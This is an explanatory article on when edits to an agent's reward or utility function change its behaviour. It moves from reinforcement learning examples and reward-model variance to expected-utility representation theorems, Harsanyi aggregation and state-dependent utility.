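# Which parts of a specified objective change an agent's behaviour

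## What it means for part of an objective to make no difference

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an objective describes what an agent should bring about. The *specified objective* is what the designer writes down, which can be a utility function (a number for each outcome), a reward function (a number for each step), or text in ordinary language.

Some parts of a specified objective have no effect on what the agent does. A chess program that always picks the move with the best chance of winning plays the same way whether a win scores 1 point or 100, with every other result scoring 0. Other edits to an objective, some of them very small, change the agent's behaviour completely. Working out which edits matter takes some care, because the answer depends on a good deal besides the objective.

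### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* and takes an *action*. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. The *reward function*, R(s, a, s'), assigns a number to the step from state s to state s' by action a. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains "Markov" as the simplifying assumption that earlier history doesn't help predict the next step once the present state and action are known.

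A *policy* is a rule giving the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The *return* of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. In every state, an *optimal* policy takes only actions that lead to the highest expected return. Return plays the same role as utility in decision theory, where a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

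A reward function is a table of numbers, and some procedure, the *optimiser*, has to turn it into behaviour. The optimiser may be exact maximisation, as in a planner that works out the best route, or noisy choice, where better actions are merely more likely. It may also be a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network a little after each attempt. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewarding a robot for picking up trash during training strengthens whatever internal routines led it to recognise and seek out trash. On Turner's account, the trained robot need not care about reward at all, and it is a mistake to read the reward function as its utility function. In the later *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner defends this claim but allows that a system that does aim at reward is more likely than he thought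 in 2022. The definitions below need only the weaker claim that the same reward function can yield different behaviour under different optimisers.

### A courier with two routes

A courier robot starts at a depot with a parcel. It can deliver the parcel immediately, or it can first take it to a workshop for a service such as gift-wrapping and deliver it from there for a higher price.

| Place | Action | Reward | What follows |
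| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot | Deliver | 10 | Task ends |
| Depot | Go to workshop | 0 | Robot is at workshop |
| Workshop | Deliver | 12 | Task ends |
| Workshop | Return to depot | 0 | Robot is at depot |

The discount factor is 0.9. Delivering from the depot is worth 10, and going to the workshop first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so a robot that maximises its return goes to the workshop. Once there it delivers, because delivering is worth 12 and turning back is worth only 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72.

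If the direct payment rises from 10 to 10.7, the workshop route still scores higher, at 10.8, so the robot behaves as before. A direct payment of 10.9 would make it deliver at once.

### Inert and decisive

The raise to 10.7 is *inert* and the raise to 10.9 is *decisive*. To say exactly what the words mean, split the specified objective into p, the part under examination, and q, all its other terms. Hold fixed the options O open to the agent, the environment E, the optimiser A, and the measure m that says which aspect of behaviour counts. Behaviour is then a function of p:

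B(p) = m(A(p, q, O, E)).

A change from p to p′ is inert if B(p) = B(p′) and decisive if B(p) ≠ B(p′). A part is inert over a range of values if every change within the range is inert, and decisive over the range if at least one change is decisive. So for the maximising courier, the direct payment is inert over all values below 10.8 and decisive over any range with values on both sides of 10.8. At exactly 10.8 the routes tie, so the set of optimal policies grows. Whether moving from 10.7 to 10.8 is inert depends on m, because a robot that breaks ties in favour of the workshop behaves as it did at 10.7.

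The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the agent's behaviour. The step from 10 to 10.7 is more than three times as large as the step from 10.7 to 10.9, but only the smaller step reroutes the robot. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the point more generally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant can change the numbers by any amount without reordering any policies, while negating a reward function with tiny values barely changes the numbers but reverses the order of the policies.

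The definition mentions five things besides p, and changing any of them can reverse the verdict.

If the workshop is closed, the robot has only one option, so neither the raise to 10.9 nor a cut to 1 would change what it does.

The environment can determine whether part of an objective makes a difference. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example. A designer trains a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt, never thinks of lava, and writes no penalty for it. Adding one would change nothing in training, where there is no lava. In a test world with lava, the robot drives straight through it, and a penalty would change its route. Smaller changes in the environment can also have this effect. Suppose one attempt in ten to reach the courier's workshop fails and leaves the robot at the depot. The value of the workshop route then drops from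 10.8 to about 10.68, so the raise to 10.7 now changes the robot's behaviour.

Changing the optimiser can have the same effect, even if the environment stays the same. *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model of noisy choice, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value). The value is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. With β = 1 and a direct payment of 10, the courier goes to the workshop first about 69% of the time. Raising the payment to 10.7 reduces this to about 52%, although the same raise does not change a maximiser's behaviour.

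Whether a change to one term of an objective is inert can depend on the other terms. If the direct payment stays at 10 and the workshop payment is cut from 12 to 11.8, the workshop route is worth 10.62, which is still more than 10, so the cut is inert. Raising the direct payment to 10.7 is also inert on its own. But if both changes are made, the robot delivers at once, because direct delivery is worth 10.7 and the workshop route only 10.62. Someone who tested each change separately would miss this effect.

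Finally, whether a change to the objective makes a difference depends on which behaviour is measured. Suppose the direct payment rises from 11 to 14. Starting from the depot, the maximising robot delivers at once in either case, so a log of its trips is the same. But its policy has changed, because it would now act differently in the workshop. With 11 waiting at the depot, turning back is worth 9.9, so the robot delivers for 12 instead. With 14 waiting, turning back is worth 12.6, so it turns back.

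### The invariance partition

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a compact way to track which changes to an objective make a difference. Suppose a function f maps every reward function over some given states and actions to an output, such as an optimal policy or a ranking of trips. Any such f divides the reward functions into non-overlapping classes, with R₁ and R₂ in the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). These classes form the *invariance partition* of f. A change to the objective is inert for f if the new reward function is in the same class as the old one, and decisive if it is in a different class. The definition of f includes the options, the environment, the optimiser and the measure, so changing any of them gives a different f and usually different classes.

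If only the courier's direct payment varies, one can write the classes out in full.

| Output | Classes of direct payments | From 10 to 10.7 | From 10 to 10.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best first move at the depot | Below 10.8; exactly 10.8; above | Inert | Decisive |
| Optimal policy, depot and workshop | As above, with a further break at 13.33 | Inert | Decisive |
| Boltzmann policy with β = 1 | Every payment forms its own class | Decisive | Decisive |

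(The break at 13.33 is where turning back from the workshop becomes worth 12.)

We can compare outputs by how fine their partitions are. Skalse and colleagues say that f is *no more ambiguous* than g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), and *strictly less ambiguous* if, in addition, the converse fails. The courier's optimal policy is strictly less ambiguous than its best first move, because anyone who knows the whole policy knows the first move, but payments of 11 and 14 give the same first move and different policies. If g can be computed from f, then f is no more ambiguous than g, because the computation cannot recover information missing from f's output.

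Some pairs of outputs cannot be ranked by ambiguity. Changing the payment from 10 to 11 changes the best move at the depot but not at the workshop, while changing it from 11 to 14 changes the best move at the workshop but not at the depot. Someone who sees both moves therefore learns more than from either alone.

Large classes make it harder to infer a reward function from behaviour (the subject of "What behaviour reveals about a reward function, and whether it holds in a new environment"), because no amount of behavioural data is enough to single out one member of the class, but they are convenient for someone who only needs the behaviour and can use any member.

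The Boltzmann row of the table reflects a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that an environment's optimal policies leave the reward function open to any change that keeps the same actions best in each state. A Boltzmann policy with known β allows only *potential shaping*, a kind of added reward covered in "Rewards that cancel over time", and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. It allows fewer changes because its action probabilities also depend on how much better one action is than another.

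### The best policy, the ranking and the learning

When someone says that a reward term "makes no difference", they may mean that the best policy stays the same, that the ranking of all policies stays the same, or that the agent learns in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The *policy ordering* is the ranking of all policies by expected return. Two reward functions with the same policy ordering have the same optimal policies, but Skalse and Abate point out that reward functions with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently. In the courier example, suppose a careless robot always heads for the workshop but, once there, delivers only nine times in ten and otherwise goes back to the depot to start again. Its expected return is about 10.58, so this policy beats delivering at once when the direct payment is 10 but loses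 when the payment is 10.7. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the ordering below it changes.

Any change to the direct payment alone reorders some pair of policies. This follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem that two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when one can turn the first into the second by some combination of potential shaping, moving reward between possible next states as above, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. No such combination changes only one of the four entries in the courier's table.

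Even if an agent only needs the best policy, the ranking of the policies below it can matter a lot, because practical training algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best one and may stop at a middling policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering.

A change to an objective can preserve the ordering and still affect how quickly an agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that designers add potential shaping to a reward because it can speed up learning without changing the optimal policies. Other changes can slow learning while leaving the best policy the same. In the courier example, the raise to 10.7 narrows the gap between the routes from 0.8 to 0.1. If the payments fluctuate from trip to trip, a learner that compares average returns needs about 64 times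 as many trips to tell the routes apart with the same confidence, because the number of trips needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found something similar in language models. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a *reward model* scores a language model's outputs and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In their main experiment, a strong existing reward model stood in for the true preferences. They compressed its scores without changing the order of the outputs, then used the compressed scores to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Although these scores ranked every pair of outputs correctly, the true reward rose much more slowly than under reward models that got a third or more of the pairs wrong but spread their scores more widely.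 The experimenters had put all the reward models on a common scale, so a difference in units does not explain the result.

*Reward variance* is the average squared distance of a score from the mean score, over the outputs that the language model currently tends to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. Because the variance depends on what the language model already produces, training with the same reward model can be fast for one language model and very slow for another.

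Squeezing a reward model's scores closer together without changing their order has no effect in *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model produces several candidate outputs and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this method. In training, widely spread but inaccurate scores have an advantage mostly early on. Over longer runs, the true reward under such models levels off sooner and can fall.

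## When only the order of outcomes counts and when the size of the gaps does

Like best-of-N sampling, an exact maximiser ignores the gaps between scores when each option has a single known outcome. If option a is best, then u(a) ≥ u(b) for every option b. Applying a strictly increasing function f to the scores gives f(u(a)) ≥ f(u(b)) for every b, so a is still best.

Such an f is called a *monotone transform*. It keeps the order of the numbers but may change the gaps between them. One monotone transform turns utilities of 0, 6 and 10 into 0, 36 and 100, and another turns them into 1, 2 and 3. In both cases, an agent choosing among the three outcomes still picks the third.

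In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and his successors found that they could derive the economic theory of demand from each consumer's ranking of baskets of goods, without assigning numbers to how much better one basket is than another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, reduce the resulting doctrine, *ordinalism*, to three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices reveal only that ranking. To an ordinalist, it is meaningless to say that someone's preference for hot chocolate over coffee is stronger than their preference for tea over herbal tea.

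Baccelli (2023) points out in *Ordinal utility differences* that a ranking alone settles some comparisons between gaps. If a is better than b and b is better than c, the gap between a and c exceeds the gap between a and b under every monotone transform. But the ranking doesn't settle whether the gap between a and b exceeds the gap between b and c. Four outcomes a, b, c and d have 24 possible rankings without ties, and 8 of them leave open whether u(a) − u(b) or u(c) − u(d) is larger.

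### Risk

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome with utility 6 and a gamble with an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the agent takes the certain outcome. It would prefer the gamble only if the gap between the best and middle outcomes were larger than the gap between the middle and worst, and a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't show which gap is larger.

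John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how preferences can pin such gaps down. Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, which give each outcome a known probability. (Deriving the probabilities from preferences as well is a matter for "Choices that cannot separate beliefs from values".) It assumes four things about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
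- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery P to lottery Q exactly when

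E_P[u] ≥ E_Q[u],

where E_P[u] is the expected utility of P. Another function v does the same job exactly when v = αu + β with α > 0. Such a change is a *positive affine transformation*. A result of this type is a *representation theorem*: a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some quantity, with a statement of how unique the description is.

Affine changes are harmless because the expectation of αu + β is αE[u] + β, which puts lotteries in the same order as E[u]. To see why nothing else survives, look for the gamble that the agent finds exactly as good as the middle outcome. With utilities of 0, 6 and 10, it is a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Any v that describes the same preferences must therefore satisfy

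v(middle) = 0.6 × v(best) + 0.4 × v(worst).

Once someone has picked numbers for the best and worst outcomes, this equation determines the number for the middle one, and the same holds for every other outcome between them. Picking those two numbers amounts to picking α and β, so no other choice remains.

The table applies three changes to the example. The last column shows how likely the best outcome must be for the agent to be indifferent between the gamble and the sure outcome.

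| Utility function | Worst, middle, best | Sure outcome | Even gamble | Choice | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 0, 6, 10 | 6 | 5 | Sure outcome | 60% |
| 2u + 3 | 3, 15, 23 | 15 | 13 | Sure outcome | 60% |
| u² | 0, 36, 100 | 36 | 50 | Gamble | 36% |
| √u | 0, 2.45, 3.16 | 2.45 | 1.58 | Sure outcome | 77% |

Squaring u reverses the agent's choice, but taking its square root doesn't, so the square root has no effect on behaviour if the agent never faces another gamble. It does change the choice once the options include a 70% chance of the best outcome. Under u that gamble is worth 7 and beats the sure outcome, but under √u it is worth 2.21 and loses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result depends on the agent having preferences over all lotteries. If the agent has only a few options, u can be transformed in more ways without changing what the agent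 chooses.

The effect of a change also depends on whether it comes before or after the expectation is taken. If the agent works out expected utilities and then squares them, it compares 36 with 25 and still takes the sure outcome. The squared expectation describes the agent's preferences over lotteries just as well as the expectation does. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call von Neumann–Morgenstern utility *relatively cardinal*, meaning that the ratios between its gaps are fixed only given that the formula takes an expectation. They argue that many economists in the post-war dispute about "cardinal utility" missed this qualification.

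### Time

Discounting and adding rewards makes the size of the gaps between them matter, much as averaging over chances does. The courier robot prefers the workshop route, which gives 12 one step later and so is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, to delivering at once for 10. Taking the square root of every step reward keeps the rewards in the same order but reverses the robot's choice, because delivering at once is then worth √10 ≈ 3.16 and the workshop route 0.9 × √12 ≈ 3.12.

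Taking the square root keeps the step rewards in the same order but lowers the ratio of the workshop payment to the direct payment from 1.2 to about 1.095. With a discount factor of 0.9, that ratio has to be at least 1.11 for the workshop payment to be worth the wait, so it no longer is.

Taking the square root of the whole return would not have changed the robot's choice, because √10.8 ≈ 3.29 still exceeds √10 ≈ 3.16. The square root applies only after the rewards are added up, and the robot then compares two totals that don't depend on chance.

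Skalse and colleagues give general limits on how step rewards can change without reordering courses of action, including partial ones. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant always preserves this order, and it also preserves the ranking of policies. Any other change must at least keep the rewards of possible steps in order and keep zero at zero. In some environments every change that meets this condition preserves the order of courses of action, while in others only multiplication by a positive constant does.

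The zero point matters here because courses of action can differ in length. Subtracting 1 from each of the courier's step rewards is a positive affine change, but it makes the robot switch to delivering at once. That is now worth 9, while the workshop route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9, because the longer route has 1 subtracted twice. So the rule that positive affine changes are harmless holds for the utility of a whole course of action but not for the rewards of its steps.

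Transforming the whole return can change the robot's behaviour once outcomes are risky. Suppose the workshop's customer pays 24 or nothing with equal probability, and the robot finds out only on delivery. The expected return is still 10.8, so the robot still goes to the workshop. If the robot instead maximises the expected square root of its return, the workshop route is worth ½ × √21.6 ≈ 2.32 and delivering at once is worth 3.16, so it skips the workshop.

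This is a practical problem for anyone who infers a reward function from people's comparisons of finished trips. If people never make mistakes, their answers give only the order of the trips, and Skalse and colleagues note that order is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Comparisons between lotteries over trips would be enough, because by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they determine the return up to a positive affine transformation.

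### Adding across people and moral theories

The scale and zero of a single agent's utility function don't affect its choices, even under risk. But they can determine which option ranks highest when someone adds several agents' utilities. Suppose a town with two residents, Ann and Ben, can build a library or a pool.

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's utilities tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
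| Library | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Pool | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Tripling Ben's utilities would not change any choice Ben makes alone, including choices between gambles, but it changes what the town builds. Adding 100 to Ben's utilities would not change what the town builds, since both totals would rise by 100. The zero matters when the options differ in whose utilities are summed. If the pool would bring in a third resident, Cal, with a utility of 2, the pool's total in the original units would be 8 and it would beat the library. If Cal's zero were moved so that the same life counted as 0, the library would win again.

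The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities at all. His Aggregation Theorem, from 1955, concerns a fixed population and an observer who ranks lotteries on society's behalf. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the observer's. The observer also respects unanimity (the *Pareto* condition): if every person finds lottery A at least as good as B, so does the observer, and if in addition someone finds A strictly better, so does the observer. It follows that the observer's utility has the form

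W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

with every weight aᵢ positive. The reason is roughly this. Unanimity makes the observer's expected utility depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. All these expectations change linearly as the probabilities change, so the dependence must be linear too.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The library ranks higher with equal weights on the original utilities, but the pool ranks higher if Ben's weight is three times as large. An observer could use either set of weights and satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that the theorem leaves the weights open. Each person's utility function comes from that person's own ranking, which gives no way to compare one person's units with another's.

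A single person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. One common proposal is to multiply each theory's value for an option by one's confidence in the theory, and add. Suppose someone has 80% confidence in a theory that counts only human interests and 20% in one that also counts animals. The first gives a meat dish 1 and a vegetarian dish 0, and the second gives them 0 and 3. The meat dish wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Double the second theory's units and the vegetarian dish wins by 1.2 to 0.8, though neither theory's own advice has changed. The exchange rate is therefore a decisive part of the objective, and someone has to supply it. (Weights within one objective raise the same issue, in "Extra terms, weights and constraints".)

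### The Sen–Weymark objection

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different doubt about Harsanyi's theorem, one that would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. But the numbers in his sum come from choices between lotteries, and they may not measure welfare.

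Suppose policy A gives Ann a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 9 and Ben 0, while policy B gives each of them 4. With equal weights, Harsanyi's observer picks A, by 9 to 8. Now suppose each person's welfare is the square root of that utility. Total welfare is then 3 under A and 4 under B, so a utilitarian picks B. On both scales, Ann is better off under A and Ben is better off under B.

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish two objections to Harsanyi. Sen objects that Harsanyi has no independent notion of individual welfare, so he can't have shown that social welfare is its sum. Weymark objects that the additive form rests on a convention, because an expectation is only one way to represent a preference over lotteries. If w is the square root of each person's utility, Harsanyi's observer ranks riskless outcomes by w₁² + w₂², which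 is no longer a plain sum of the individual numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer with a further theorem. They start from a utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by adding up welfare. They assume only that each person's welfare puts certain outcomes in the same order as that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so the square-root case is still possible at this stage. They then suppose that the utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the axioms and treats lotteries as equal when everyone is indifferent between them. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must now be additive in the utilities as well as in welfare. The functions that convert welfare into utility therefore have to satisfy

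f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ),

where zᵢ is person i's welfare and each individual's weight is already included in fᵢ. If outcomes vary continuously and people's welfare can vary independently, the only solutions available are straight lines. Welfare is then a positive affine transformation of utility, which rules out the square root. Any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions ends up maximising a weighted sum of welfare, although the weights may still be unequal.

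One can avoid Harsanyi's conclusion by denying that the axioms, or unanimity under risk, should bind a social observer. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard these as serious objections to his premises, but the objections don't support the charge that his theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

Greaves thinks the critics' question has no definite content. Calling one cube "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. On this account, talk of well-being before decision theory was similarly unsettled about the size of gaps, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves considers rival scales, such as the number of distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or whatever physical quantity in the brain underlies happiness. But a scale built from rankings of gambles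 is at least connected with how much a change matters, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a count of brain states. Greaves calls the conclusion tentative. It also conflicts with the previous reply, because if "welfare" has no definite meaning apart from choices under risk, Fleurbaey and Mongin's extra welfare numbers are uninterpreted mathematics.

But both replies have the same consequence for what an observer does. If the range of outcomes is rich enough, an observer who always ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities must give up one of Harsanyi's conditions, whatever "welfare" means.

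### Whether the gaps measure strength of desire

A more general version of the doubt applies to a single agent. Cardinal utility may only describe choices under risk, and the gaps between utilities may not measure strength of desire. Someone might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing because each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, or because they dislike gambling, and the same utility function fits both cases.

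Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms mention only preferences between lotteries, so nothing about felt intensity follows from them without a further premise. But the gaps between utilities still affect observable choices, whatever the agent feels. Suppose an agent can have the middle outcome for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. If the utilities are 0, 6 and 10, it switches to the gamble once the chance of the best outcome passes 60%. Squaring the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order but moves the switch to 36%.

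The gaps in utility between outcomes may be real even if other formulas could describe the same choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* illustrates this point with length. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could replace every length m with 10^m and multiply instead. The physical facts would be the same, though we would have to rewrite the laws of physics to fit the new numbers. The paper is mainly about degrees of belief, but the comparison also applies to utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew a similar comparison with temperature, which originally had only an order and acquired meaningful gaps as thermometry developed.

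Reading the gaps as strengths of desire requires a premise that links the two. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe a natural candidate: a person weakly prefers an even chance of x or y to an even chance of z or w exactly when the preference for x over z is at least as strong as the preference for w over y. They think it begs the question as a defence of Harsanyi, because it assumes the agreement he needs. It can still be true of some agents but not others. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two scales to agree up to a positive affine transformation.

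There is some evidence that people don't meet such conditions. Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean asked people how much they would pay to swap one gamble for another, where each gamble had two equally likely prizes. On average, people offered $44 to swap a gamble on $8 or $100 for one on $74 or $100, but only $24 to swap a gamble on $6 or $8 for one on $6 or $74. Both swaps raise one prize from $8 to $74 and leave the other unchanged, so both add ½[u(74) − u(8)] to expected utility. If strength of preference followed differences in expected utility, the offers should have been about equal.

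The result doesn't show which assumption fails. People may not value a gamble by averaging the utilities of its prizes, or their stated strength of preference may not follow differences in utility. In either case, someone who wants to add up the strengths of people's desires can't simply take them from a utility function fitted to those people's gambles.

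## Choices that cannot separate beliefs from values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, unlike most real choices. Someone buying health insurance has to judge how likely an injury is, but an observer sees only the purchase. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities and utilities together from an agent's choices, and his theorem is the best-known support for the idea that bets reveal beliefs.

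### Savage's theorem

Savage describes a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is one way the world might turn out, an outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. (These states are possibilities that the agent is unsure about, unlike the courier's states, which are places it can be.) If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

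Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)),

where the sums run over all states s. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause: only one p will do, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states, but similar theorems cover finite cases.

Suppose an agent would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it snows. We can infer that the agent thinks rain more likely only if $100 is worth as much to it in the rain as in the snow. Under that condition, enough comparisons of this kind yield a probability for each event.

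Savage included two axioms meant to keep the value of an outcome from depending on the state. Roughly, one requires that swapping an outcome for a better one improves an act, whichever state the swap affects. The other requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. These axioms exclude an agent who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, but they allow one for whom every outcome matters four times as much in one state as in another.

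### Same purchases, different beliefs

In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen uses health insurance to illustrate the problem. Someone may buy it because they think an injury is likely, or because they think an injury is unlikely but would be very bad for them.

Suppose a buyer chooses among three contracts. With no cover, the buyer's utility is 0 if injured and 12 if healthy. With partial cover it is 5 if injured and 9 if healthy, and with full cover it is 9 if injured and 3 if healthy. The table shows the expected utility of each contract under two probabilities of injury and two sets of utilities. The second set is the first with every injured utility multiplied by 0.625 and every healthy utility multiplied by 2.5.

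| Chance of injury | Utilities if injured, if healthy | No cover | Partial | Full | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | u, u | 6 | 7 | 6 | Partial |
| 0.8 | u, u | 2.4 | 5.8 | 7.8 | Full |
| 0.5 | 0.625u, 2.5u | 15 | 12.8 | 6.6 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.625u, 2.5u | 6 | 7 | 6 | Partial |

Changing the beliefs alone changes the agent's choice, and so does changing the utilities alone. Changing both together doesn't affect the choice between these contracts or any others, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. These products are the same in the first and last rows, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5.

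The same trick works for almost any pair of beliefs. If p and q both give every state a positive probability, then

p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x),

so an agent with beliefs q and utilities [p(s)/q(s)]u(x) makes the same choices as an agent with beliefs p and utilities u(x). Since the expected utilities themselves are equal, and not only their order, even a noisy chooser of the Boltzmann kind would behave identically.

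Savage's uniqueness clause is still correct, because it compares only descriptions in which utility doesn't depend on the state. But the axioms can't enforce that restriction, because they concern preferences, and both descriptions give the same preferences. Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that one could describe every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, with all states equally likely, and attribute all differences in their behaviour to their values. Choices don't even show which states an agent thinks possible. An agent may ignore a state because it gives that state zero probability, or because it thinks the state quite likely but values all outcomes there equally.

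Choices reveal more about utility than about beliefs. Within any state the agent gives nonzero probability, the rescaling is only a positive affine transformation of utility, so choices still show how the agent values outcomes there. But they don't show how utility differences in one state compare with those in another, and we can't infer the agent's beliefs without that comparison.

For someone specifying an objective, this means that a change to an agent's values can be cancelled by a change to its beliefs. If an agent buys more cover than expected, its designer may have specified that losses matter more after an injury, or the agent may have come to overestimate the risk. Its choices alone don't show which. (A similar trade-off, between an agent's reward and its way of planning, comes up in "Whether every behaviour fits some objective".)

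The difference can matter when someone tries to change the behaviour. Mononen's example is a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should redesign them, but if people think only reckless drivers crash, it should run an information campaign. In the insurance example, if the buyers in the first and last rows both adopt an expert's estimate that the chance of injury is 80%, the first buyer switches to full cover, while the last already believed this and keeps partial cover.

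Not all new information separates the buyers' beliefs from their values. Suppose both buyers take a medical test and agree that the result is twice as likely for someone who will be injured as for someone who won't. Both then double the weight they give to injury relative to health, so they still make the same choices.

### What counts as a constant prize

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem arises even if prizes must have the same value in every state, because someone has to decide which prizes those are. In their example, the prizes are sums in two currencies and the states are different exchange rates. Baccelli (2019) gives a simple version in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

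Crowns and marks are two currencies. A crown is worth one mark if event E happens and half a mark if it doesn't. An agent doesn't mind whether it wins 100 crowns if E happens or 100 crowns if E doesn't. If a crown always has the same value to the agent, the agent must assign E a probability of 1/2.

In marks, the same agent is indifferent between receiving 100 marks if E happens and 50 marks if it doesn't. If a mark always has the same value, and value is proportional to the number of marks, then 100 × q(E) = 50 × (1 − q(E)), so E has a probability of 1/3. The crown and the mark can't both have constant value, because the exchange rate between them varies. Assuming that either one does gives a unique probability for E, but the agent's choices are the same whichever currency the observer uses.

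Frank Ramsey tried to separate beliefs from values by starting with an event of probability one half, which he would identify by the agent's indifference about which side of a bet on it carries the better prize. Baccelli points out that this indifference is equally compatible with a probability of 1/3 and suitably rescaled utilities. Ramsey defined the starting event as one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, but this is an assumption about the agent's values that its bets can't establish.

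Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed restoring uniqueness by asking agents about a new kind of hypothetical act, in which a separate experiment with known probabilities determines both the prize and the state. For example, one could ask the two insurance buyers which contract they would want if a fair coin decided whether they got injured. The first buyer would still want partial cover, but the second, with utilities 0.625u and 2.5u, would want none, as in the third row of the table. One can work out their utilities across states from these answers, and then infer their beliefs from their real purchases.

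Nobody can offer such a choice, so the method has to rely on what people say they would do in an imagined situation. But Savage aimed to use only choices among acts.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Savage's theory requires outcomes whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) explains why one might doubt that any exist. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. But how good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how good a swim with cramp is depends on whether the swimmer drowns. At every stage, the swimmer's preferences depend partly on how probable these further events are.

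The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without this division. It gives both a probability P and a utility U to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent does. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

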